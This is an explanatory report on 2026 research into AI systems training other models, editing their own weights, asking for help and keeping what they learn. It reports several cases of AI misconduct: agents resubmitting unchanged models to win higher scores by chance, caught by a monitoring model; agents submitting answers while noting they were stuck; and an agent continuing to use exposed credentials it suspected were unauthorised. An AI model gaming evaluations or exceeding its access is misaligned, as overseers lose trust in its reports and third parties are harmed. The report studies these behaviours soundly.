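| No training guidance | 20.2% | 58 | 7 | 12.0% |
| None | 26.7% | 86 | 5 | – |

In three cases, the agent did worse with part of the guidance than with none. The parts may depend on each other, since each one requires files that the agent produces by following another part. Some of the differences may also be noise, because the experiments used only one base model.

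Guidance on logging and planning had the largest effect on how many versions the agent tried. Without it, the agent evaluated 30 versions instead of 111. Yu and colleagues attribute many of the failures to lost information, such as which version to evaluate or which server was running. Because they removed the logging and planning guidance together, the result doesn't show whether the agent lacked good plans or only reliable records.

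### A menu of methods

AutoTrainess limits the agent's choices to make its work more reliable. TrainExplorer does nearly the opposite by trying to stop agents from settling on the first method they think of.

Its developers collected more than 300 research papers on training data and methods and turned them into a searchable library. A planning agent picks methods from the library that suit the benchmark, the model and the time available. A second agent proposes an experiment, a third carries it out and a fourth analyses the result. Each experiment changes only one component of an earlier attempt, such as the data or the training method, which makes it easier to identify why a score rises.

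With GLM-5.2, TrainExplorer scored 39.0% on PostTrainBench, compared with 31.7% for the same model in Claude Code. TrainExplorer changed its training objective or data source from one run to the next 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. On the programming benchmark, Claude Code reached its best score after about four hours and spent the rest of its time adjusting the mix of examples without improving that score. TrainExplorer tried both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

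The developers tested the two ideas separately on Qwen3-1.7B. The full system scored 37.8%. It scored 32.5% without the planning stage and 34.2% when each experiment could change several things at once. Both ideas seem to help, although this test again used only one base model.

The planning result is weaker evidence of the agent's own ability to plan than it seems, because removing the planning stage also removed the library, which people had filled with papers from seven fields that match the seven benchmarks. An agent with a less familiar weakness would have to find such papers itself, and the developers expect the method to work less well where little literature exists. The system also picked its final model by benchmark score, which again makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new questions.

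### Repairing ten named failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) separated practice from testing more carefully. An alignment failure is behaviour that conflicts with what developers or users want, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with a user who is wrong. The team chose ten such failures and had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 train small open models to avoid them.

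For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, trained the model for about 30 minutes and shared its score with the others. A separate copy of Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark questions or copied answers from a stronger model.

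The agents worked towards three to five benchmarks per failure without seeing the test questions. For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

*c* = (trained score − untrained score) / (perfect score − untrained score).

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, (*c*₁ · *c*₂ · … · *c*ₙ)^(1/*n*). Suppose a method achieves 75% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and 10% on a third. The ordinary average is 53%, but the geometric mean is 38%, so an agent gains little by improving results on two benchmarks and neglecting the third. A method that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, school maths or ability to follow instructions did not count.

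Anthropic, where the team did this work, reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the model trained with the top method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents never knew about. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The improvement did not carry over when the agents worked towards only one benchmark, so people's choice of several tests was an important part of the method.

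The monitoring model found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a higher score by chance. An earlier version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures, meaning those that have good tests.

### The comparison with human researchers

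Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas before submitting them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 tested methods. The highest of that many noisy scores is usually partly luck. On average, the agents needed 6.4 hours of testing to overtake the best human idea. For deception, Anthropic compares the 85% of the gap that Claude closed with 20% for the human ideas, but the 20% is an average over six researchers' proposals. Claude's best method did about 20% better than the best human one.

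Chen and colleagues also ran a fairer test of the value of ideas. They started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well. For failures with good tests, current agents apparently don't need a person to suggest where to begin, at least when they can read the same literature.

### When a weaker model trains a stronger one

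Chen and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. That version had received some initial training on good behaviour but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method, and it had to address all ten failures together.

Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. The comparison favours Sonnet 5 because it optimised for the same kind of audit that measured its success, while production training must also address many other problems.

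### What the laboratories report about their own work

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, the figure is based on an Epoch AI scale that runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). "Leads" means level 4, at which AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. By August, more than 90% of the work had reached at least level 3.

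Level 5 comes close to the six steps of self-teaching. A system at that level would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all without human involvement. Anthropic says Claude has not reached this level in any area it measured.

Anthropic calculated these figures from its own records, including Slack messages, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate work by AI is risky. The company plans to publish the index regularly, but August is still the latest month available.

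OpenAI announced in the same month that it had developed an automated "research intern". CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously* (2026) says OpenAI uses this name for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI next aims to build an automated "researcher" by March 2028. Both companies' definitions leave a person in charge, and neither measure covers how often a system finds and corrects its own weaknesses.

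### Training another model and training oneself

In nearly all of these experiments, a strong model trained a much weaker one. In PostTrainBench, for example, Opus 4.5 wrote medical questions and answers for a small model to learn from. An agent trying to improve itself has no better model to copy.

Chen and colleagues' work is more relevant to self-teaching because they banned such copying. About three quarters of their agents' methods used text that the small model had written itself, and Sonnet 5 improved a model slightly stronger than itself. But most of the ten failures are bad tendencies rather than gaps in knowledge that practice alone can't fill. For example, a model that knows the right answer can learn from its own output to stand by that answer when a user disagrees.

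People also named the weakness and supplied a way to measure it. Within those limits, agents did some of the diagnosis. AutoTrainess, for example, had them sort failures by cause. But Chen and colleagues say their agents have nothing to work towards without benchmarks.

Catastrophic forgetting could also go unnoticed in PostTrainBench, which scores each model only on the target benchmark. Chen and colleagues checked three general abilities in their main experiments. This is better, but it would not reveal whether a model had become worse at, say, another language.

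A more direct test would ask an agent to improve a copy of the model it runs on wherever that copy is weak, with outsiders controlling the final evaluation. None of these studies did that. The agents mostly trained models with 1.7 to 7 billion weights, each on a single chip. The same number of attempts on a leading model would cost far more.

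## Can a model edit its own weights without training?

In all the training jobs above, an algorithm calculated how to change the weights. A weight edit skips this calculation and overwrites chosen weights with new values. Researchers had already made such edits themselves. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that a language model could make them too.

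### A large model repairs a small one

The blog post *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 131,072 of the 0.8 billion weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B, or 0.016%. Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, the small model tended to repeat itself, so 85 of its first 96 answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes). Astra could read and change the small model's weights in Python and have it answer practice problems in up to 50 rounds. Astra traced the repetition to a signal from two of the small model's layers and weakened that signal. On MATH-500, the share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93% to 33.1%. The small model also became better at following instructions. The session took about 20 hours, according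 to Inc. Russia.

Takehi and colleagues also had Astra edit Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely repeats itself. At best, its MATH-500 score rose from 6.8% to 7.7%. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause that an edit could remove. In the Qwen model, Astra had apparently removed an obstacle to abilities the model already had.

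In Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who wasn't involved in the experiment, says Astra probably learned its skill from training on earlier experiments in which people did the same thing. According to the article, the edited models are thousands of times smaller than Astra, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could repair itself.

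### How a model works on its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, edit a copy of itself without using a stronger model.

A session starts with a diagnostic test, in which the researchers' program has the model answer 256 practice maths problems. The program then reports how many answers were right, how many ran out of tokens or ended in repetition, and what share of the finished answers were right. The model can also read every graded answer.

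The model then works in turns, each time either running Python code, which can read and replace weights, or requesting one of 20 forward passes. A forward pass normally means running one text through the network once, but here a single request can cover hundreds of answers. The model can use a request to answer practice problems with and without its edit. It can also read its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next.

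The Python session blocks both gradients, the calculations that determine which way training shifts each weight, and the optimizers that make those shifts. The model therefore has to choose new values itself or write a rule that produces them. It may not edit the input or output layers, or multiply a whole block of weights by one number, because that scaling would act like a change of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words.

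### Weakening a direction

One kind of edit treats a hidden state as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If a model's average hidden state differs between answers that finish and answers that don't, the direction from the first average to the second is associated with not finishing. Let *u* be an arrow of length 1 in that direction.

A layer adds its results to the hidden state through tables of weights called output matrices. If *W* is such a matrix and *x* is its input, the layer adds *Wx*. The edit replaces *W* with

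*W* − *αuu*ᵀ*W*.

The term *u*ᵀ*Wx* measures how much of the layer's output points along *u*. The edit subtracts a fraction *α* of that part and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose a layer with two dimensions adds (3, 4) and *u* is (1, 0). The part along *u* is 3, so with *α* = 0.05 the edited layer adds (2.85, 4).

A direction may accompany unfinished answers without causing them, so the model has to test whether weakening it helps. In a paired test, the edited and unedited versions answer the same *m* problems with the same seeds, the numbers that fix a model's random choices. For each problem *i*, the program calculates

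*d*ᵢ = share of answers right with the edit − share right without it.

The average of these differences, *δ*, is the estimated effect. Its standard error, which indicates how far chance could have moved it, is

√( Σ(*d*ᵢ − *δ*)² / (*m*(*m* − 1)) ).

Pairing prevents one version from getting easier problems than the other, but it doesn't remove all the luck, because even the unedited model can give different answers when it runs twice with the same seeds.

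### One session from symptom to edit

Fan and colleagues used two protocols, or sets of rules. In the first, the model alone decided whether to submit its edit. One session under this protocol limited answers to 4,096 tokens to speed up testing. In the diagnosis, 80.5% of answers hit this limit, and 96% of those that finished were right. The model concluded that its reasoning was sound but too long.

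The model compared hidden states from the two kinds of answer and found the largest difference in the late layers, so it edited layer 56 and then layer 48, mostly by weakening the direction that separated the two kinds. No test on more than ten problems showed any benefit, and most showed harm. After eight forward passes, the model guessed that the problem might begin earlier in the network, so it read the hidden states of the first half and moved to layer 8. It calculated a direction there from 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers and removed 5% of that direction from the layer's two output matrices.

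With this edit, the model scored 3.3, 1.1 and 8.5 percentage points higher in three paired tests. The last test covered 39 problems with three answers each. Of those 117 answers, 14 were right only with the edit and 4 only without it, a net gain of 10, or 8.5%. By then the model had used all its forward passes, and it submitted the edit.

The three results are not fully independent, because each test included all the problems from the previous one. The problems also came from the set the model had used to find the edit. On 490 held-out problems, with eight answers per problem and a limit of 16,384 tokens, accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 58.3%. If the edit had no effect, a gain at least this large would occur about 4% of the time.

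In an earlier session, the model studied an answer that repeated the same four sentences until it reached the length limit, and found that the hidden states returned to almost the same values every 32 tokens. It then edited ten matrices. The edit helped on ten such problems that the model had picked but made almost no difference on a broader set of thirty, so the model withdrew it. That decision was sound, and many of the agents in the earlier experiments didn't check their work this carefully.

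### Eight sessions with an outside check

The second protocol added a check in which the researchers' program tested the edit on 256 practice problems that the model couldn't read or use during the session. The model then decided whether to submit or withdraw the edit. It could also test up to four edits side by side, and it was instructed to test the parts of an edit separately.

| Session | Edit | Change on the reserved problems | Accuracy on held-out problems (original: 57.2%) |
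|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time-step bias raised by 3.0 in 7 layers | +2.5 points | 57.8% |
| 2 | A direction in layer 63 reversed | +6.6 points | 61.3% |
| 3, 4 and 7 | None kept | – | Withdrawn |
| 5 and 6 | Decay rates changed in 1 and 9 layers | +0.2 points each | Withdrawn |
| 8 | Time-step bias raised by 0.5 in 48 layers | +2.5 points | 63.8% |

The model withdrew in five of the eight sessions and submitted an edit in the other three. The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are far too large to be due to chance, but the gain in session 1 could be. Two sessions under an earlier version of this protocol had produced no submission, so two of eight sessions led to a clear improvement, or two of ten if the earlier ones are counted.

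Session 2 used the formula above with *α* = 5. Subtracting five times a component leaves −4 times the original, so the edit reversed the direction and made it four times as strong. Session 8 instead changed the time-step bias. In 48 of the model's 64 layers, this bias affects how fast a running memory of the text fades as new text arrives. According to the model, a higher bias makes the memory fade faster, so that long reasoning gets stuck less.

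The check helped reject useless edits, but it was a poor guide to how much an edit would help. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 both gained 2.5 points on the reserved problems, but on the held-out problems session 8's gain was more than ten times session 1's. The check used shorter answers and had a standard error of more than a point, which probably explains part of the difference.

Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so the gains didn't accumulate. The sessions differed only in the model's random choices. Fan and colleagues write that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over the eight sessions, which is true for the order in which they happened to run. But no step compared a new edit with the one already in use, so if session 8 had come before session 2, accuracy would have fallen from 63.8% to 61.3%.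 The researchers leave it to future work to have an edited model run the next session on itself.

### Better at maths or better at stopping?

On one held-out problem, the original model repeated a single sentence 549 times until it ran out of tokens. With session 8's edit, it finished and answered correctly. The overall figures suggest that most of the improvement came about in this way:

| Version | Answers that finished | Right answers | Right answers as a share of finished ones |
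|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.4% | 57.2% | 86% |
| With session 2's edit | 71.2% | 61.3% | 86% |
| With session 8's edit | 73.9% | 63.8% | 86% |

The last column follows from the other two, assuming that every answer cut off at the limit was wrong. The edited models finished more answers, and the finished answers were right as often as before, so the models evidently learned to stop before the limit and did not learn new mathematics. The newly finished answers may belong to harder problems, which could hide a small improvement in reasoning, but these figures give no evidence of one.

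This result is an example of an edit improving the use of an existing ability rather than adding a new one. It is still useful because users need the model to finish its answer, and the edit adds no computation to later answers. But a higher token limit or a different temperature might give users some of the same benefit, and Fan and colleagues don't compare their edits with such changes. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) repeats the MIT experiments with Claude Opus 5.5 as the editor and adds a control for temperature when testing the largest of the original claims.

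An edit of this kind wouldn't help the clinic's translation model, because weakening a direction can't supply words that the model never learned.

### Repairing a damaged copy

When an edit fails to help, the model may have searched badly, or no edit may be able to fix the fault. To separate these possibilities, Fan and colleagues created a fault deliberately. In a copy of the 27B model, they overwrote eight rows of one output matrix in layer 30 with random numbers. The copy then solved none of 200 held-out problems, while the undamaged model solved 58.5%. They told the model only that some values had been corrupted.

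The model first looked for the damage in the earliest layers and made several edits that didn't help. It then compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median weight. The largest weight was 1,397 times the median in the damaged matrix and at most about 162 times the median in the others it examined. The model wrote a rule that capped weights at 15 times the median, which raised the copy's accuracy from 0% to 33.0%.

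The model's diagnosis located the damage correctly but overstated its extent, so the model also applied its rule to 19 healthy matrices. When the researchers applied the rule to the damaged matrix alone, accuracy rose to 55.0%, close to that of the undamaged model. When they applied it only to the other 19, the copy solved a single problem. The unnecessary changes therefore lowered the copy's accuracy by 22 points.

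The repair also improved performance on tasks the model hadn't used to find it. On 600 image problems, the damaged copy scored 7.3%, the repaired copy 70.2% and the undamaged model 84.3%. The model had reduced the noise enough for the rest of the network to work again, but the repaired rows did not resemble the original weights.

This is good evidence that the model can find a fault and fix it, but the fault was unusually easy to detect. The random numbers had 200 times the spread of the normal weights, so they would show up in a simple comparison. The researchers needed a fault this extreme because at 20 and 60 times the spread, the model still solved easy problems about as well as before. The model that did the repair was also running on undamaged weights, so its reasoning was intact.

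### What happened with smaller models

Fan and colleagues gave the same tasks to three smaller models of the Qwen3.5 family:

| Model | Attempt to improve itself | Accuracy of the damaged copy after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | No edit | No edit |
| 4B | Withdrew its edits | 0% |
| 9B | Submitted an edit; accuracy fell from 47.5% to 0% | 0% |
| 27B, limit of 16,384 tokens | Withdrew its edit | – |
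| 27B, limit of 4,096 tokens | Submitted an edit; accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3% | 33.0% (in a separate session) |

The 2B model called itself "a text model without actual neural network weights", and about 90% of its code failed. The 4B model's edits were guesses, such as adding random noise to its weights. In 17 paired tests, the edited version solved none of the problems and the original solved 40–50%, but the model kept adding changes until the session ended.

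The 9B model tested its edits only on problems it already failed, so the tests could not show whether the edits had damaged its existing abilities. While trying to repair its damaged copy, it printed a measure of spread for each matrix. The figure for the damaged matrix was about eight times that of any other, but the model neither mentioned nor used this evidence, which was what it needed for the repair. The 27B model changed its plan when a test went badly, and this seems to have mattered more than knowing about any particular edit.

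Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. The repair sessions support this best, because all four models had the same task, tools and time. The self-editing comparison is weaker evidence. The 27B model withdrew its edit at the token limit all sizes shared, so none of the four improved itself. Only the 27B model got a session with the lower limit, which reduced the compute its tests needed. Luck could also have played a part, because in most cases each size had only one session, and the 27B model succeeded in only some of its sessions.

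*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), a different test, offers some support. It gave models 42 tasks that involved reading, repairing, writing or compressing the weights of other networks. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 0.40, Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.47 and Opus 5.5 scored 0.54. These scores suggest that more capable models do better, although not necessarily because they have more weights.

### What people supplied

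The 27B model decided which answers to compare, which layers to edit, how strong the edit should be and whether to submit it. The researchers supplied much of what came before and after:

- a diagnosis that identified unfinished answers as a problem, and an instruction to repair its cause
- practice problems with correct answers, and a program that graded the attempts
- advice to study unfinished answers first, test edits at several strengths and keep only what helps on fresh problems
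- ready-made functions for finding the direction between two groups of hidden states and for calculating *W* − *αuu*ᵀ*W*
- in the second protocol, the check before submission.

The model therefore didn't have to notice its weakness, and the diagnosis it received had already separated failures of reasoning from failures to finish. The supplied functions also suggested a known technique. Session 8's edit is better evidence of the model's own contribution, because none of them was designed to change the time-step bias.

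A useful edit doesn't prove that a model understands its weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that the editor may have found it by search. The session that ended at layer 8 involved a good deal of search. The model ran 15 paired tests, and most of its earlier edits did harm. Measurements of its hidden states narrowed the options, but they first led it to the wrong layers. An edit found by search is just as useful to the user if it works on new problems, but search depends on quick and reliable tests.

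### How far the results have been confirmed

Fan and colleagues tested one model family and measured the effects of the self-edits only on maths problems, so the edits may have had undetected effects on other abilities. Their paper is a preprint, and The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication as of 26 November 2026, ten days after the paper appeared.

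Other researchers have started to check the MIT work. Besides the experiments with Claude, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), a working note, covers which of the MIT results hold up and which claims its authors would moderate. *Same Fix, Different Weights* reports that Claude recognises some familiar structures in a network's weights but falls back on prior expectations when asked what data the network was trained on.

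Marasini and colleagues found that leading agents could read small networks and write working ones for simple control tasks, but couldn't yet repair language models. This seems to conflict with Astra's repair of the Qwen model and with the 27B model's self-edits. Different faults, tools or time limits could explain the discrepancy. The agents also had trouble telling impossible edits from difficult ones. A model working on a natural weakness of its own has to make the same distinction, because nobody can tell it beforehand whether any edit would help.

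## Do systems start this process unasked and keep what they learn?

In nearly all the experiments, people told a system to improve or built a program that made it try. In ordinary use, an agent just gets a task. If it lacks something it needs, it can guess, give up, ask for help, look for instructions or practise. Anything it learns helps later only if the agent can still access it in the next session.

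### Do agents ask when something is missing?

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask for help when their instructions are incomplete. Annotators removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 150 programming tasks and 150 database questions from existing benchmarks. One question asked about "quick pit stops" without saying how short a quick stop is. Another asked for figures on northern California schools but named southern ones. The agent could ask a simulated colleague for help. This colleague was a language model that revealed a missing fact only when asked about it.

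The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, and the share of the gaps it asked about:

| Model | Database: solved with full information | Database: solved when it had to ask | Database: gaps asked about | Programming: solved with full information | Programming: solved when it had to ask | Programming: gaps asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
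| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

The models could do most of these tasks when they had all the facts, so the drop comes from the missing information and how they dealt with it. But the solve rates understate how good they were at asking, because an agent had to resolve every gap to solve a task. If a task has four independent gaps and an agent has a 61% chance of asking about each, it asks about all four in about 14% of attempts. It does so in at least one of three attempts about 36% of the time, which is close to Claude's actual result on the database tasks.

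An agent could also find every gap by asking about everything, which would waste people's time. Trinh and colleagues therefore combine the share of gaps found (*R*) with the share of questions that were relevant (*P*):

score = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

An agent that finds four of five gaps but asks 50 questions, 8% of them relevant, scores only 14.5%. The best score was 57.5%, by Claude on the database tasks. In programming, no model scored above about 41%. Trinh and colleagues suspect that models tend to guess in programming because they know many common ways to write a program and fall back on one of them.

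Most gaps became apparent only during the work. Claude asked about 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task's text. So although models are poor at predicting their failures, they have another chance to notice problems while working.

Systems that notice a problem don't always act on it. A language model judge sorted more than 3,600 failures by type. The GPT models mostly carried on confidently with a false belief and rarely used the option of asking. Claude more often recognised its uncertainty, but in 45% of the failures that the judge attributed to misalignment with the request, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. On impossible tasks, GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle far more often than it responded correctly. Chen and colleagues, who ran that test, also cite a case outside the laboratory.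 During the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, one agent acknowledged that using exposed credentials might be unauthorised, but the activity continued.

An agent that doesn't know what counts as a quick pit stop lacks a fact that it couldn't learn through practice. The results therefore measure how often agents notice an obstacle and ask about it, but not whether they would look for a manual or set themselves exercises if they lacked a skill. The agents also had a tool for asking questions, which may have prompted them to ask.

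### What agents save, and whether it helps

Claude stores information from chats in a separate database and consults it when needed, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. Personal agents, which work for the same user over weeks or months, can save more. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes two, Hermes and OpenClaw, which keep files, memories and skill files. Hermes also has a profile of its user and a searchable history of past sessions.

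Xue and colleagues tested whether this material makes agents better at later tasks. In most of their tests, the user gave the agent something to save by stating a preference, explaining a procedure or correcting a mistake. The model and harness then determined what the agent wrote down and when it reread it. The tests used 26 series of tasks, with every task starting in a fresh session. The agents did the later tasks both with and without access to what they had saved.

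With Hermes as the harness, all seven models did better when they had access. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored between 0.49 and 0.57 without saved material and between 0.66 and 0.75 with it. The gain depended on what they had to carry over:

| What the later task required | Average gain | Range across the models |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a fact, such as a preference or rule | 0.30 | 0.23–0.37 |
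| Using a correction instead of the old version | 0.26 | 0.12–0.36 |
| Repeating a procedure with several steps | 0.10 | 0.03–0.19 |
| Consulting stored information at the right moment | 0.08 | 0.05–0.11 |

Of these, procedures are the most like skills, but agents gained much less from saving them than from saving facts. Judging from the logs, this may be because Hermes often completed a procedure but left it in the transcript, or spread it over several nearly identical notes, so a later session had no skill file to open. In other cases, the information was available, but the agent acted before looking it up.

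Xue and colleagues made five changes to the harness to address such failures. One made the agent check its saved material before acting, and another made it replace outdated information at the end of a session. With the model MiniMax-M2.7, the five changes doubled the gain from corrections, from 0.12 to 0.24. The overall gain rose only from 0.13 to 0.15, an increase smaller than the variation between runs. The changes also interfered with each other. Storing facts in a stricter format raised the score for facts from 0.77 to 0.80, but the score for procedures fell from 0.55 to 0.30.

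With the same model in a different harness, Agent-Zero, access to saved material lowered the overall score by 0.08. The tasks were artificial, and Xue and colleagues had decided what was worth remembering, so the experiment measures how well agents keep and reuse what they save, but not whether they notice what they lack.

Robotics offers a better example of saved skills that build on each other. *ASPIRE* (2026) describes a system that writes and repairs programs for controlling robots and saves the repairs that work. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that, on ten long tasks it had not practised, the system succeeded in 4.7% of attempts with an empty library and 30.5% with skills from 90 shorter tasks. Programming a real robot with a different body also took fewer resources when the system had skills learned in simulation. The system still failed in more than two thirds of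 its attempts at the long tasks, but few of the other experiments show so clearly that saved skills help with new tasks.

Even when a simulator can check whether a robot has picked up a cup, the choice of tests matters. In ReSkill, another robotics system, revised skills repeatedly did better on the eight room layouts used for development but not on others. Its developers then required revised skills to do better on layouts whose records the agents couldn't see.

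### Do the weights have to change?

Researchers disagree about whether saved notes, skill files and tools are enough, or whether an agent also needs continual learning in its weights.

In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning in language models a "huge huge problem" and predicted that researchers would not solve it within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed. Transformer reports that two people at Anthropic were more optimistic. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the company had some evidence that the problem is "not as difficult as it seems", and researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

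The pessimists can point to catastrophic forgetting, which researchers first observed more than 35 years ago and which may be worse in larger language models. The human brain seems to avoid it by dividing the work between the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly and with little overlap, and the neocortex, which changes slowly. Google's Titans design, from December 2024, divides the work similarly. A small memory module changes its weights during use when the input is surprising, while the main model stays fixed. Low-rank adapters, small sets of added weights like those in TRACE, also protect the original model, but according to Transformer they can't handle large changes in skill.

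Others think scaling up existing methods will make the problem unimportant. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects the result to be indistinguishable from human learning. For instance, a model with a long enough context could keep everything from its first six months in a job, including information about the company's customers and habits, without changing its weights.

Patel answers this view in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a June 2026 essay. He argues that training with automatic checks works best in fields where a model can also repeat its practice easily. In programming, a thousand agents can attempt the same task in identical copies of the software. Checking whether an agent has ordered the right item from an online shop is as easy as checking code, but the shop would block a thousand agents trying out its checkout. Patel thinks this helps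 explain why models have improved more slowly at operating computers than at programming. Developers can build copies of websites for models to practise on, and he expects AI to make this easier soon.

Nobody can build such a copy for starting a company, winning a court case or running an election campaign. The result may take months or years to appear, and a model can't rerun the campaign with one decision changed to see what made the difference. It would have to learn from a few unclear experiences, but Patel estimates that models in training need about a million times as much data as people do. He concludes that models should learn from their work after release, because that is the only way they can find out what users want and which mistakes they make. He also thinks this learning has to change the model's weights, since a context that keeps growing is impractical and compressing experience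 helps a learner to generalise.

His argument fits the evidence on self-teaching fairly well. An agent can run its file converter on the same log a thousand times, but the clinic can't keep replaying a patient's misreading of a leaflet. The weakest part is the assumption that practice in simulators won't prepare a model for the rest of the world. Patel calls this an open empirical question. His evidence that such practice may not carry over is a remark by Amodei that models trained on short contexts can do worse on long ones, and he admits he may be reading too much into it.

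The published evidence up to November 2026 doesn't support Douglas's forecast. Patel was still arguing in June that models need to learn from deployment, and no experiment published since then involves a released model that keeps updating its weights throughout its use. People could disagree about what counts as "satisfying" in the forecast, and laboratories may have methods they haven't published. But tests of repeated self-improvement from the second half of the year show forgetting and instability in much smaller settings.

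### Do gains last and carry over?

*Aspire* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to the robotics system) tested nearly the whole sequence of steps. An agent receives only a vague goal, such as becoming a better physicist. It has to work out what the goal requires, find its gaps, choose data and a method, test itself and decide when to stop. It can train the weights or change the harness. The final test, which the agent never sees, consists of 520 questions and tasks that experts wrote for six such goals.

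Agents regularly completed a round of training or of changes to the harness. But improvements from training were rare and unstable, and the best harness an agent produced did worse than the human-engineered Qwen-Agent. The agents often trained on data that didn't match the goal and relied on their own overly narrow tests. Further rounds could erase earlier gains. The agents had trouble with diagnosis, planning, checking and keeping what they learned, which suggests that the whole process is difficult for them even when they have permission to carry it out.

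*RSI-Env* gives a more mixed picture. In *RSI-Env* (2026), an agent tried to improve itself with goals of varying precision. The table shows its scores on three tests. In the third row, each score comes from a run in which the goal named the relevant ability:

| Goal or feedback | Contest maths | Factual questions | Command-line tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any changes | 53.3% | 82.0% | 12.4% |
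| A general, open-ended goal | 56.7% | 77.2% | 9.0% |
| A goal that named the ability | 53.3% | 88.0% | 14.6% |
| Guidance from benchmark results | 60.0% | 65.6% | 18.0% |

With the open-ended goal, the agent also raised its score on graduate-level science questions from 65.2% to 73.2% by changing its harness. This is evidence that an agent can make some improvement without a target that people have defined. But the same run lowered its scores on factual questions and command-line tasks, and the run that improved its factual knowledge lowered its science score to 53.0%. An agent that checked only the ability it was working on would have missed these declines. The gain in maths equals one more correct answer out of 30.

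In *S3Gym*, Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026) tracked improvement over many rounds of practice in seven text-based games. Seven models practised for 30 games and took a test after every third game. The practice versions were more forgiving than the tests. In Snake, for example, hitting a wall had no effect in practice but ended the game in the test. After each move, the model estimated how many points it had earned but never saw the real score. The models kept either the full record of their earlier games in the context or a summary they had written.

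Summaries led to more improvement than full records in 25 of the 49 pairings of model and game, full records led to more in 21, and the other 3 were ties. A summary helped when a short rule was enough. In Tetris, o3-mini benefited from advice to consider the next block and avoid leaving holes. In Snake, GPT-4o wrote itself sensible advice to move towards food and avoid walls, but this didn't help it navigate around particular obstacles.

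It is hard to tell from these comparisons how much the agents learned. The measure of improvement counts only results above an agent's starting score, and each test consisted of just three games, so luck alone would produce some apparent progress.

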